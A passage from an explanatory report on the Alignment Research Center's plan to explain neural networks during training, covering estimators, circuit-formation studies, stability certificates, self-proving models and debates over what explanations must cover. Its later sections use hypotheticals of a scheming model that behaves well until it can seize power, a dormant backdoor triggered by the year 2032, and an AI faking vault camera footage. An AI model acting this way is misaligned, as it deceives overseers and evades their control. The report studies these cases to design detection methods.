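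For f(x) = x₁x₂, the only table with entries other than zero is the one for pairs:

S = [0, 1/2; 1/2, 0],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The fourth-order cumulant of such a function is 48 times the sum of the diagonal entries of S × S × S × S. Each of the two diagonal entries is 1/16, which gives 48 × 2/16 = 6, as expected. With tables of many degrees, each cumulant becomes an infinite sum. Every term of the sum takes several tables, links them by their shared inputs, multiplies the linked entries and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this contracting a tensor network.

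ARC calculates that the explanation has room for all the tables the estimator needs if the number of hidden neurons, n₁, is greater than the number of samples the estimator is compared with, 1/ε². With 100 inputs, for example, the table for triples has a million entries. A hidden layer of 2 million neurons has 2 million trained weights, so the explanation could hold this table and still be no longer than the list of weights.

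ARC believes it can learn the tables alongside gradient descent, although its post doesn't describe a procedure. This is plausible because each hidden neuron in f makes a fixed contribution to every table, multiplied by its trained weight vᵢ. When a training step changes vᵢ, the tables change in proportion, so an explaining algorithm could update them without starting again.

Doing this separately for every neuron would be too slow. In the example with 100 inputs, each neuron contributes to a million entries in the table for triples but has only 100 first-layer weights, so the update would take about 10,000 times as long as the training step. But because the hidden layer is so wide, the effect of a training example on f depends almost entirely on the example and the network's error on it. The algorithm might be able to update the million entries once per example instead of separately for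 each neuron. That would take much less work than the training step, which processes 200 million first-layer weights.

This is the closest ARC has come to describing concretely how an explanation could grow during training. The explanation has a definite form and size, the estimator can use it, and there is a plausible way to update it. This also avoids a search with no signal, because the explaining algorithm only has to track a function whose form ARC already knows, rather than discover a hidden pattern.

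As of ARC's 2025 post, adding up the infinite series of tensor networks was still unsolved. The estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, but it needs a faster method if the layer is merely large. ARC was looking for efficient ways to contract arbitrary networks of tables and to recognize early which networks contribute too little to matter. A network can contribute substantially only if every table in it can strongly amplify some input, so the estimator could stop evaluating a network as soon as it found a table that can't.

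In later ARC work on related problems, Hilton and colleagues report an estimator with the logarithmic speedup for contractions of random tensors, and another for the output covariance of any series of linear operations. The second result covers networks of any depth with arbitrary weights, but only if they have no activation functions. Neither result solves the two-layer problem, where training selects the tables and the output depends on more than their covariances. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still described learned networks as a key challenge.

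Even a full solution would cover only an unusually simple kind of training, in which the hidden neurons respond to the same things before and after training and f is a weighted sum of their outputs. In a language model, training also changes what the neurons respond to, and later layers build on what earlier ones have learned. ARC also doesn't know whether its method would be practical. The algorithm is likely to be complicated, which could make it slower than sampling. But its guarantee covers the worst possible weights, so it might do better on typical ones.

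### The next cases

Half-spaces offer a simpler test of learning. ARC could train the vectors to lower some loss instead of drawing them at random, and look for an explanation that it could learn at the same time. The problem may be so simple that no explanation is needed even for trained vectors, in which case success would again reveal little about finding explanations.

In a 2025 post, ARC calls for work on recurrent networks with random weights, which it expects to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons. A multilayer perceptron uses new random weights in each layer, but a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so the effects of a coincidence can build up. Recurrent networks can also in principle carry out any computation. A random one is therefore much more likely to contain interesting structure by accident. With no training to observe, the estimator would have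 to find this structure itself.

This makes random recurrent networks a better test of ARC's ideas than the random cases it has solved. ARC's idea of explanation by compression also requires a method for incompressible networks, which a solution could supply. The most general version of the problem replaces the network with an arbitrary computer program that stops within a fixed number of steps. An estimator that worked for every such program, given the right advice, would also work for every neural network architecture, because a neural network is a program.

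ARC would also like to train both layers of the two-layer network, make the hidden layer closer in size to the input, add more layers, and use more realistic inputs. Wu and colleagues expect that learned networks, and networks whose weights an adversary has chosen, will require a record of how the weights were chosen. Real input data is also difficult because it usually comes as a collection of examples, while cumulant propagation starts from an exact description of the inputs.

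Even small networks can be difficult when every layer is trained. The networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection all have fewer than 1,500 parameters. Following their training to produce a useful explanation would test the proposal much more directly than another result about random weights.

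## Experiments that follow or build explanations during training

Several research groups have tracked the structure inside a network as it trains, or have trained a second, checkable object alongside a network. None of them set out to test ARC's proposal or produced an explanation in ARC's sense. But their results are relevant to the proposal's premises that structure forms in steps a parallel learner could follow, and that a checkable object can be learned alongside a network with tolerable overhead.

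### Gradual change before a sudden jump

The step-by-step search argument works best if structure builds up gradually. "Grokking" seems to be a counterexample, because a network memorizes its training examples and much later, quite abruptly, starts to get new examples right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies this in small transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The main network has a single layer with 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it solved the rest only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

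The researchers first worked out by hand what the finished network does. It treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. For inputs a and b, it scores each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would not be enough, because an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 at k = 14. At k = 35 the same answer gets −0.99, and with equal weights its five cosines add up to only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

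Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run. At each point they measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training examples without them.

| Epochs | Performance | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network learns its training examples but fails on new ones | Not yet in use |
| 1,400–9,400 | Loss stays flat on training examples and new ones | Removing them does more and more harm |
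| 9,400–14,000 | Loss on new examples suddenly drops | The mechanism is in place, and the network sheds what it memorized |

The mechanism therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs in which neither loss changed much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably drove this, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalized. This fits ARC's reply that the network's training must have had a gradient to follow.

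However, the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, so someone watching at epoch 2,000 would not have known which ones to measure. Choosing them is easy for anyone who already knows to look at frequencies, because there are only 56 and each can be tested separately, without trying all 3.8 million sets of five. Finding out that frequencies were the right description was much harder and took a lot of manual work. The measures also can't predict when the jump will come. The researchers explained the network without altering it, but their method was still post-hoc.

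### Structure across language-model checkpoints

Researchers can't watch every step of a language model's training, so they compare checkpoints, the copies some developers save along the way. The best-known early result concerns induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, and every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the models' benefit from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss.

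*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines 10 checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion parameters. On one training dataset, the induction circuit formed by 20 to 25 billion tokens, and "attention sinks", heads that direct their attention to the start of the text, formed 10 to 20 times later. A test for induction identified most of the final circuit within about the first 1% of training. In every final induction head sampled, a measure of the head's activity had already risen by the time the head crossed the threshold for performing induction. But the sample included only heads that became induction heads. Using this rise as an advance warning during training would also require knowing how many other heads showed it without becoming induction heads.

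*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the order in which the parts of one mechanism appear. The researchers gave prompts with labeled examples to two sizes of the OLMo-2 model. Labels recurred in some prompts and appeared only once each in others.

| Ability | 1 billion parameters (six checkpoints) | 7 billion parameters (five checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that recurs | Present by 21 billion tokens | Present by 42 billion |
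| Usually giving no label when none recurs | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present by 42 billion |
| Retrieving the label for the right class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion |

An explanation built in the same order could add each part to the earlier ones. But the smaller model's second ability appeared during a gap of more than 500 billion tokens, so it could have formed suddenly or over the whole gap. The test used only 30 prompts of each kind, and a third model performed at chance at every checkpoint.

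All these studies looked for structure that people already knew about. A crosscoder is more general. Like the sparse autoencoder, it learns a dictionary of features, but it learns one dictionary for several checkpoints and gives each feature a separate vector at each checkpoint. If a feature's vector is very short at one checkpoint and long at the next, the feature has emerged in between. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to four checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion parameters, and reports a jump in the handling of syntax between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Each crosscoder took 6 to 12 hours to train on one GPU, which is little compared with training the model.

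*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a better idea of how much of a description carries over between checkpoints. For each of four models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, it fits a single dictionary to the output layer as it changes during training. The dictionaries capture 81–92% of the variation, with only 1–2% of their features active at a time. For the smallest model, the paper also trains 32 separate dictionaries, one per checkpoint. A shared dictionary comes within 10 percentage points of these at every checkpoint, despite having only 2–4% of its features active, compared with 11–14% for the separate ones.

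This is encouraging for ARC, because an explanation that mostly carries over needs only small updates. But both methods learn from all the checkpoints at once, so they use later checkpoints to describe earlier ones, which a parallel learner couldn't do. They also only describe the models, without changing them. The part of the variation that a dictionary misses could contain much of what a model has learned, as Bushnaq's estimate for sparse autoencoders suggests.

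*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) argues that all the necessary parts of a circuit have to line up during the same stretch of training, instead of accumulating step by step. If each of three parts independently lines up in one stretch out of 1,000, all three coincide about once in a billion stretches. If training could keep each part once it formed, a few thousand stretches would be enough. The researchers report that their data favor simultaneous alignment. Their theory depends on an assumption about how thoroughly training explores before a circuit forms, which they have not proved for transformers.

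The disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may be partly about what counts as a circuit. *The Kinetics of Training* counts only parts whose individual removal destroys the ability, which favors mechanisms that are useless until complete, whereas in the addition network each frequency adds its own share to the score. Sudden formation would also be less of a problem for ARC's proposal than it seems. If the parts take a long time to line up, the explaining algorithm has just as long, and it doesn't have to guess the circuit in advance. It does have to recognize the circuit once it forms, and in most of these studies people had already decided what to look for.

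### Controllers with stability certificates

Control engineers have a well-developed way of learning a checkable companion together with a network. Suppose a neural network controls a motor that balances a pendulum upright. Engineers want to know from which starting positions and speeds the pendulum is certain to end up balanced. They can prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and

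V(next state) < V(current state)

at every step until the system reaches the goal. For example, if a controller always reduces a robot's distance x from its target by a tenth, the next distance is 0.9x. V = x² then falls to 0.81x², so the robot must approach the target.

A suitable V for a neural controller is hard to write by hand, so researchers train one. Yang, Dai and colleagues do this in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly use gradients to search for states that violate the conditions, then adjust the controller and V together to remove the violations. After training, a separate program proves that the conditions hold throughout a region. V can be a neural network, and nobody needs to read it. In this respect it is closer to ARC's idea than any description of features is.

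Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that joint training often fails from a random start because an untrained controller may make the system unstable. They therefore first train the controller to imitate a classical one, then fit V to that controller, and finally train the two together until the verifier accepts them.

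The controllers have 177 parameters and their neural certificates have between 321 and 342, so each certificate is nearly twice as large as the network it certifies. With the best design on the pendulum, a run took 259 seconds. The second and third stages took about 94 seconds and enlarging the certified region took 137, which leaves at most 28 for the imitation stage. Even without the enlargement, the work involving the certificate took more than three times as long as learning a controller by imitation. All five runs succeeded, but before enlargement the certified region covered on average only 23% of the area used in training. With an ordinary network as V, it covered 7%.

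ARC's formula would allow a fixed multiple like this. The growth in Yang and colleagues' verification times with problem size is more worrying.

| System | Numbers describing its state | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, fully observed | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Simplified drone, fully observed | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Simplified drone with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

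The controllers in this table have eight neurons per layer. When a system isn't fully observed, the state includes the errors in the controller's estimates, so the count doubles for the pendulum. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that V always decreases took under a second for a pendulum but 5 to 10 hours on a GPU for a robot arm.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods did, and verified them 40 to 10,000 times faster than an older solver. As with compact proofs, much of the remaining computation goes to covering the worst case, which ARC's estimator doesn't have to do.

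These experiments show that gradient descent can find a controller and a useful certificate together, at least for small systems. They don't show that it can find a certificate for whatever controller ordinary training produces, because the joint stage changes the controller until a certificate fits. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty on the weights to make verification easier. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) goes further and trains the controller to imitate a system that is stable by construction. These methods all make the network easier to certify, whereas ARC's train-and-explain version must work with any training algorithm.

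It is also unclear how much this reduces performance, because the main comparisons are between certified controllers. V proves one fact about the controller's behavior in a system whose equations the engineers already know, but it doesn't describe how the controller works. There are no comparable equations for the world a language model acts in.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a network to produce a checkable proof of each answer. A person writes the verifier and proves that it will reject wrong answers, whatever proof a model gives. The model then only has to learn to produce proofs that the verifier accepts.

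Their test task is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof consists of the numbers 1 and −1, because

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 53 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger. These checks take only a few operations and never accept a wrong answer.

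The researchers trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters in several ways and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

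Learning to give proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The added computing time depended heavily on the method. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own accepted proofs, took a month and four days on one GPU. Runs with intermediate working took about 75 minutes each, roughly 1/650 as long. The working makes the training examples longer, however. An example with only the answer contains three numbers, and one with a proof and three steps of working contains 14. If training time grows in proportion to length, training on the longer examples would take nearly five times as long.

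The models also proved answers that needed more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than carry out the steps they were shown. But those steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor and the proof together. ARC can't assume that anybody knows such an algorithm for explaining a language model.

A self-proving model handles rare failures by having a verifier check every answer, whereas ARC's estimator estimates their probability in advance. Of every 1,000 answers from the best model, the verifier accepts about 960, all of them correct. It rejects the other 40, although about 26 of those are correct too. The verifier would catch even a mistake that the model made once in a billion answers. This requires an exact definition of a correct answer and a verifier for it. Nobody has these for a question such as whether a plan will lead to a catastrophe.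 The method also needs a separate model for each task.

Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted a version of their reinforcement-learning method, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, for full-size language models. Training against an automatic check can evidently scale, partly because the check ignores the inside of the model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which trains the verifier as well as the prover, notes that work based on access to the weights, such as compact proofs, gives stronger guarantees but does not yet scale to the models studied in the paper.

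All of the methods in the table change the network, because learning to write proofs changes a model that previously only gave answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the original model, the "solver", unchanged and training a second model, a "translator", to write a checkable argument for the solver's answer. The "legibility tax" is the accuracy that a model can lose when it learns to make its answers checkable.

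Of these experiments with companions, this one comes closest to explaining a network without altering it. But it tests faithfulness only by requiring the translator to reach the same answer as the solver. The translator's argument may be unrelated to how the solver found that answer, so a solver that was right for a bad reason would pass the check.

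## What the search should be rewarded for explaining

Engineers who train a controller together with its stability certificate know which conditions the certificate must meet, and Amit and colleagues could write down exactly what makes a proof of a greatest common divisor valid. ARC's search has no target that definite. Gradient descent lowers whatever score its designers choose, even a bad one, so the score largely determines what the explanation will contain. ARC has proposed surprise accounting as the score, but Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that any score could steer the search toward the facts that matter for safety.

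### True facts that mislead

An explanation can mislead an estimator even if every statement in it is true. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple sum to illustrate how an estimator should respond to new facts. The task is to add up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Proofs for all 20 digits bring it to 78, the exact sum.

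Now suppose that someone who knows all the digits presents only the proofs for digits of 5 or more. There are nine of these, and they add up to 60. The estimator keeps its default of 4.5 for the other 11 digits and returns

60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5.

Every proof is correct, but the estimate has gone from 12 too high to 31.5 too high. ARC's rule against generalizing from observed cases keeps the error from being larger. Someone who treated the nine digits as a random sample would estimate the sum at 133.

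In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues show how badly such cherry-picking can distort an estimate. Take a million numbers, each equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001. Their sum is typically about 1 in size, but revealing only the positive ones drives the estimate to about 500. Revealing the negative ones would correct the estimate, but only after the estimator had received a large share of the list. For some infinite sums, someone who chooses which terms to reveal next can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms the estimator already has, even though the true sum is finite.

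The appendix shows that a debate, in which one side looks for arguments that raise the estimate and the other for arguments that lower it, is a natural remedy but can also fail. Suppose that 300 of 900 hidden numbers are 2 and the other 600 are −1, so they add up to 0. The two sides take turns revealing one number each. After 300 turns each, the side arguing for a high sum has revealed a total of 600 and the other a total of −300, so the estimate is 300. The estimate is too high because each of the first side's numbers moves it twice as far, not because that side has a better case.

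A poorly chosen reward would make an algorithm that searches for explanations produce misleading ones, even without any intent to deceive. If developers rewarded the search for explanations that imply a low risk of catastrophe, it would tend to collect true facts that make catastrophe look unlikely and leave out the others.

ARC's 2022 answer was to require robustness where mathematicians are already confident. Each sound informal argument should have a formal version that keeps the estimate close to the right value, whatever other arguments anyone presents. How close depends on the problem. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like random ones, the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Arguments that change this estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it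 by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptography, so a good estimator should be very hard to move that far.

An estimator could pass any fixed list of such tests by storing the answers, so ARC planned to keep a large private set of problems. At the time, the researchers believed that every precisely defined estimator general enough for the task would also accept bad arguments. The requirement also doesn't help with sums like the one above, because no short argument can protect the estimate, and the only complete safeguard is to calculate all 20 unrelated digits.

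### Errors an estimator could have foreseen

The 2024 paper looks for a more basic rule, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. (ARC did most of this work in 2023.) The idea comes from ordinary reasoning about probability. Someone who expects tomorrow's news to raise their estimate should raise it today. As a formula,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is some part of that set. Before the estimator receives the proof about √101, its best forecast of what it will estimate afterward should be its current estimate, 90. A stricter version says that the error should also be unrelated to the estimator's other estimates. If it were related to one of them, adding some multiple of that other estimate would give a better answer.

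This rule doesn't stop cherry-picking, because it takes the set of arguments as given and ignores how somebody chose them, which is also evidence. An estimator given the selection rule "show only digits of 5 or more" could infer that the remaining 11 digits lie between 0 and 4. With an expected average of 2 for those digits, the estimate would be 60 + 22 = 82, only 4 away from the truth. ARC's explaining algorithm is a known program, so in principle an estimator could allow for how it selects facts. But a search with billions of steps wouldn't select them by a rule this simple, and somebody would have to work out what its choices imply.

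Christiano and colleagues found the rule hard to use for other reasons. An estimator could satisfy it by recognizing questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current estimate, without becoming more sensible on other questions. The rule also gives little guidance on how to build an estimator, because even its simplest consequence involves the estimator's own code.

They therefore tried a version that compares estimates with true values over a whole family of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

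avg[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

which means that X is no help in predicting the error. Suppose that Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator that always returns 3c₂ has the right average. But its error is 2c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can predict the error exactly. With X = c₁, the formula gives 2 instead of 0.

The team tested this version on two problems. For the average product of several correlated bell-curve quantities, they proved that computing even a simple linear estimator that is accurate is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a difficult puzzle. For the permanent of a table, standard regression produced an estimator that was accurate with respect to three predictors. But it sometimes returned a negative number for a table with only positive entries, whose permanent has to be positive. A more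 natural estimator avoided this problem but wasn't accurate. They concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any formal rule about unpredictable errors matches people's intuitions.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Even a search that never cherry-picked would have to decide which facts to explain. Matolcsi thinks this is where ARC's project is most likely to fail. During his time there, he noticed that people often agreed to postpone the hardest questions until they had solved the problem of empirical regularities. ARC recommends his 2025 posts to readers who want to understand his objections.

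His main example is that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason involves the 2008 election, the economy at the time and ultimately all of history, but none of that is in the network. Anyone who studies only the weights has to accept as a brute fact that the two words usually appeared together in the training text.

But if the search can accept brute facts, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when the prompt asks it to", since that held in every test. This explanation would be useless for safety, because a model that behaves nicely only until it can seize power would pass the same tests. Statements become complicated enough to conceal a deception somewhere between "Obama" and good behavior, and Matolcsi didn't see how to say where.

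ARC's plan at the time was to have the score reflect how important each fact was to explain, rather than to separate facts that need explaining from facts that don't. The search would have a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the computation used in training, and would explain the easiest and most important things first. ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the search would have explained every part of the model's behavior that could hide deception. Deciding how to divide the budget is the problem of capacity allocation.

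To work as intended, the formal language of explanations would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom, so that the search gained nothing by explaining it further. It would also have to make good behavior easy to break down. If the model was scheming, the search should quickly find that the model wants power and that pretending to be nice in tests is a good way to get it, and this finding should improve the search's score. Matolcsi knew of no plan for building such a language and doubted that one was possible.

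He also describes the opposite error, in which the search explains too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. If the facts take 30 bits each to state separately and 40 bits together with a common law, the law wins by 20 on a score that counts bits, however long it takes to find. The search might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and have none left for finding the deception. The compute needed for explaining, relative to training, would also have no limit, because the search would be looking for things that training never found.

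Matolcsi gives several reasons why it wouldn't be enough to tell the search to ignore the outside world and explain only how the model thinks. A model's knowledge of the world is probably mixed up with its way of thinking, and some of that knowledge matters for safety. For example, estimating how often a model will see a signal to start a coup requires knowing what inputs the model expects. A model's thinking may also be full of patterns that the model can't account for, as human psychology is. A search rewarded for explaining all these patterns could again run out of budget.

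The score would therefore have to reward explaining what the model understands. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. It is hard to say what "understanding" would mean for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which find the second-largest number in a list.

### A catastrophe detector as a guide

Another of ARC's ideas for directing the search was to decide what counts as a catastrophe and work backward from there. ARC assumed that a program could reliably determine whether any action a model proposes would be catastrophic, but would be too slow to check every action. If the program were fast, developers could simply use it to block the catastrophic actions. According to Matolcsi, most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there relied on this assumption of a reliable but slow detector.

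Such a detector is conceivable. Developers might trust a weaker model but not a stronger one. With enough time to reason about a single action, the weaker model might correctly judge an action that the stronger model produced in a moment. But researchers disagree about how much a model improves with extra reasoning time. A model that reasons for a very long time, perhaps in debate with many copies of itself, might also stop being trustworthy. ARC hoped mainly to learn from the easier problem and drop the assumption later.

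With a detector, developers can treat the stronger model and the detector as one long computation that outputs "catastrophic" or "safe", and the search only has to explain why the output is almost always "safe". By tracing the output back through the detector, the search could find which parts of the stronger model affect it and focus its limited resources on them. What the model writes after "Barack" would hardly ever matter. Matolcsi agrees that this might make capacity allocation easier in theory, but nobody had a plan for tracing the output back, and he didn't feel that ARC was much closer to a solution with a detector than without one.

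In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, a commenter asked whether a detector could make the whole problem formal. If a second neural network generated the inputs from random numbers, how often the detector goes off would be a purely mathematical question about three known programs. The reply was that this only moves the difficulty to the second network, which would have to learn from real data to generate realistic inputs, so its behavior would contain brute facts like the one about "Obama". The commenter pointed out that ARC could also build an explanation of the generator during its training. That would limit the computation needed, but the explanation would still have to deal with those facts.

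One of ARC's researchers first answered Matolcsi by proposing a more limited goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that could be applied convincingly to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something even if the current plans for it failed. Matolcsi asked for a use that didn't depend on handling empirical regularities. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only possible exception they had found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't find compelling. The researcher still expected empirical regularities to be no harder than the rest of the problem, and easier to think about once ARC knew what an explanation looked like.

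### Goals, tools and pretraining

Some explanations refer to what somebody is trying to do. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how it gets there. In a world full of people and AI systems, any short explanation of events would have to refer to what some of them are trying to do.

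But steps like these can hide what ARC wants to find. Suppose the entire explanation for the diamond on camera is that the AI guarding the vault is competent and aims to make the cameras show a diamond. This explanation holds whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the video. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, and the explanation includes only the fact that these helpers pursue the goals they were given. Matolcsi never learned how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

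Christiano later agreed with the point about helpers. He wrote that if an AI system builds another one, both the developers and the AI that built it will be unsure whether the new system is aligned. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will solve this problem, and can only offer its methods to AIs doing research as it does to human researchers. That answer accepts a limit on what ARC's plan can guarantee, and it leaves open how far an explanation may rely on the goals of people or systems that already exist.

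Tools raise a different difficulty, because the success of a model that uses them depends partly on things outside its weights. A model that runs Python code needs the interpreter to work, and one that searches the web depends on what is there. An explanation of the weights therefore can't fully account for the model's success. In Matolcsi's time, ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much about the outside world as the model knows. Matolcsi replied that such an explanation seems to cover only why the model believes it will succeed, but ARC agreed that it wanted to explain why the model actually succeeds.

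Finally, it isn't obvious what the search should explain during most of a language model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text (pretraining), and only later train it to carry out tasks. During pretraining, there are no diamonds to protect and no catastrophes for a detector to look for. ARC's answer was that the search should explain why the model predicts text well, in a form general enough to adapt later to any particular behavior. Pretraining itself is a precedent, since it gives a model general abilities that developers can adapt to a task with fairly little further work. Matolcsi grants that explanations might work the same way, but finds the proposal daunting because the search would have to build a fully general explanation of the model's abilities before anyone knew which of them would matter.

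### Whether gradient descent already makes the right trade-offs

A defender of ARC's plan replied in the comments that the same objections would seem to show that language models can't learn. A model doesn't have enough parameters to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, so it has to learn a general rule, which takes less space. But no rule will produce "Obama", so the model has to memorize that. Gradient descent makes these trade-offs as it lowers the loss, without developers specifying which facts to memorize and which to cover with a rule.

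The defender hoped for a score that makes the search follow the same trade-offs, treating a fact as an axiom only to the extent that gradient descent had made the model do so. "Obama follows Barack" would then count as an axiom, and the search would have no reason to rediscover Newton's theory if the model hadn't. But a model that deceives people does so by reasoning toward a goal, so its deception isn't a brute fact within the model. A score that ran properly in parallel with training wouldn't treat it as one either.

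Matolcsi was not convinced. He didn't find it very surprising in principle that training solves the problem for models, since it favors simple theories that fit the data. But this preference doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, and an explanation must also reliably account for scheming, even though scheming doesn't improve the model's performance or make anything simpler. It must do this without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance, and he couldn't see what sort of score would single out scheming.

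The strength of this objection depends on what the scheming does. Suppose a model answers well in training because it wants developers to deploy it. Its scheming is then part of the reason for its low loss, so an explanation of the loss that left it out would be missing a step, and the defender's argument works well. Now suppose a model has an ordinary desire to be helpful and a separate mechanism that takes over once the model infers that the year is 2032. That mechanism plays no part in any good answer during training. A search that followed only what lowers the loss would not be rewarded for explaining it, which is the situation Matolcsi describes.

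### Explaining everything that is computation

Christiano returned to these objections in 2026, after rejoining ARC. He said that in 2025 ARC still expected to accept some logical facts without explaining them, such as the chess players' rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. He called this scary in retrospect. If a search is allowed to accept the value of a queen without explaining it, it is hard to say why it should not be allowed to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

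ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. Christiano's example is a chess-playing model that is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. If the model normally wins half of its games, it would win about 1.9% of them without the queen. Playing 1,000 such games would give an estimate of this rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Christiano thinks ARC should be able to calculate the rate more accurately from the rules of chess and the two programs, without playing the games. Nothing outside the computer affects the result, so ARC could not justify calling it an empirical regularity. If the opponent were a person, the explanation would need facts about how that person plays.

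Christiano sees chess as a good test because it can be done in stages. ARC would first need to estimate how likely White is to win from a given position if both sides move at random. He expects this to involve tracking features of the position through the game, and then more and more complicated interactions between them. ARC could then explain why the network that a modern chess program uses to judge positions gives judgments that match the results of random play. He thinks success would put ARC perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

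The search no longer has to choose between behaviors, because the explanation has to cover all the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator handles the unstructured rest. This also deals better with the example of the model that waits for 2032. Training put the dormant mechanism into the weights, so an explanation of the whole model should include it, even if it never helped lower the loss.

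ARC now allows brute facts only about the data. It would learn facts about the inputs, take them as given, and calculate how the network behaves on inputs of that kind. Christiano doesn't think ARC needs a strict line between acceptable and unacceptable facts, because it can prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up only a tiny part of a model's parameters, but "The model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires specifying the model. ARC wants a huge collection of simple facts from which it can derive the model's performance.

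Christiano admits that the complicated fact could be true, for example if someone generated the data at random and threw away every example on which the model misbehaves. He argues that no reasonable learning system would adopt such a strange hypothesis. But it is less strange than it sounds, because developers sometimes train a model on an earlier model's best answers. ARC would then need an explanation of the earlier model too.

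If someone picks a function at random and trains a network on its values, no explanation of those values is shorter than a list of them. Christiano doesn't see this as a threat, because a dangerous model has to do some interesting work internally, such as planning or drawing inferences, and he thinks the results of this work can always be separated from simpler facts about the data.

Mike Winer, who wrote the 2026 overview by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the division with inputs that follow a bell curve of known width but unknown mean. ARC would use samples only to estimate the mean and would calculate the rest. This gives a smaller expected error than running the same samples through the network and averaging the results.

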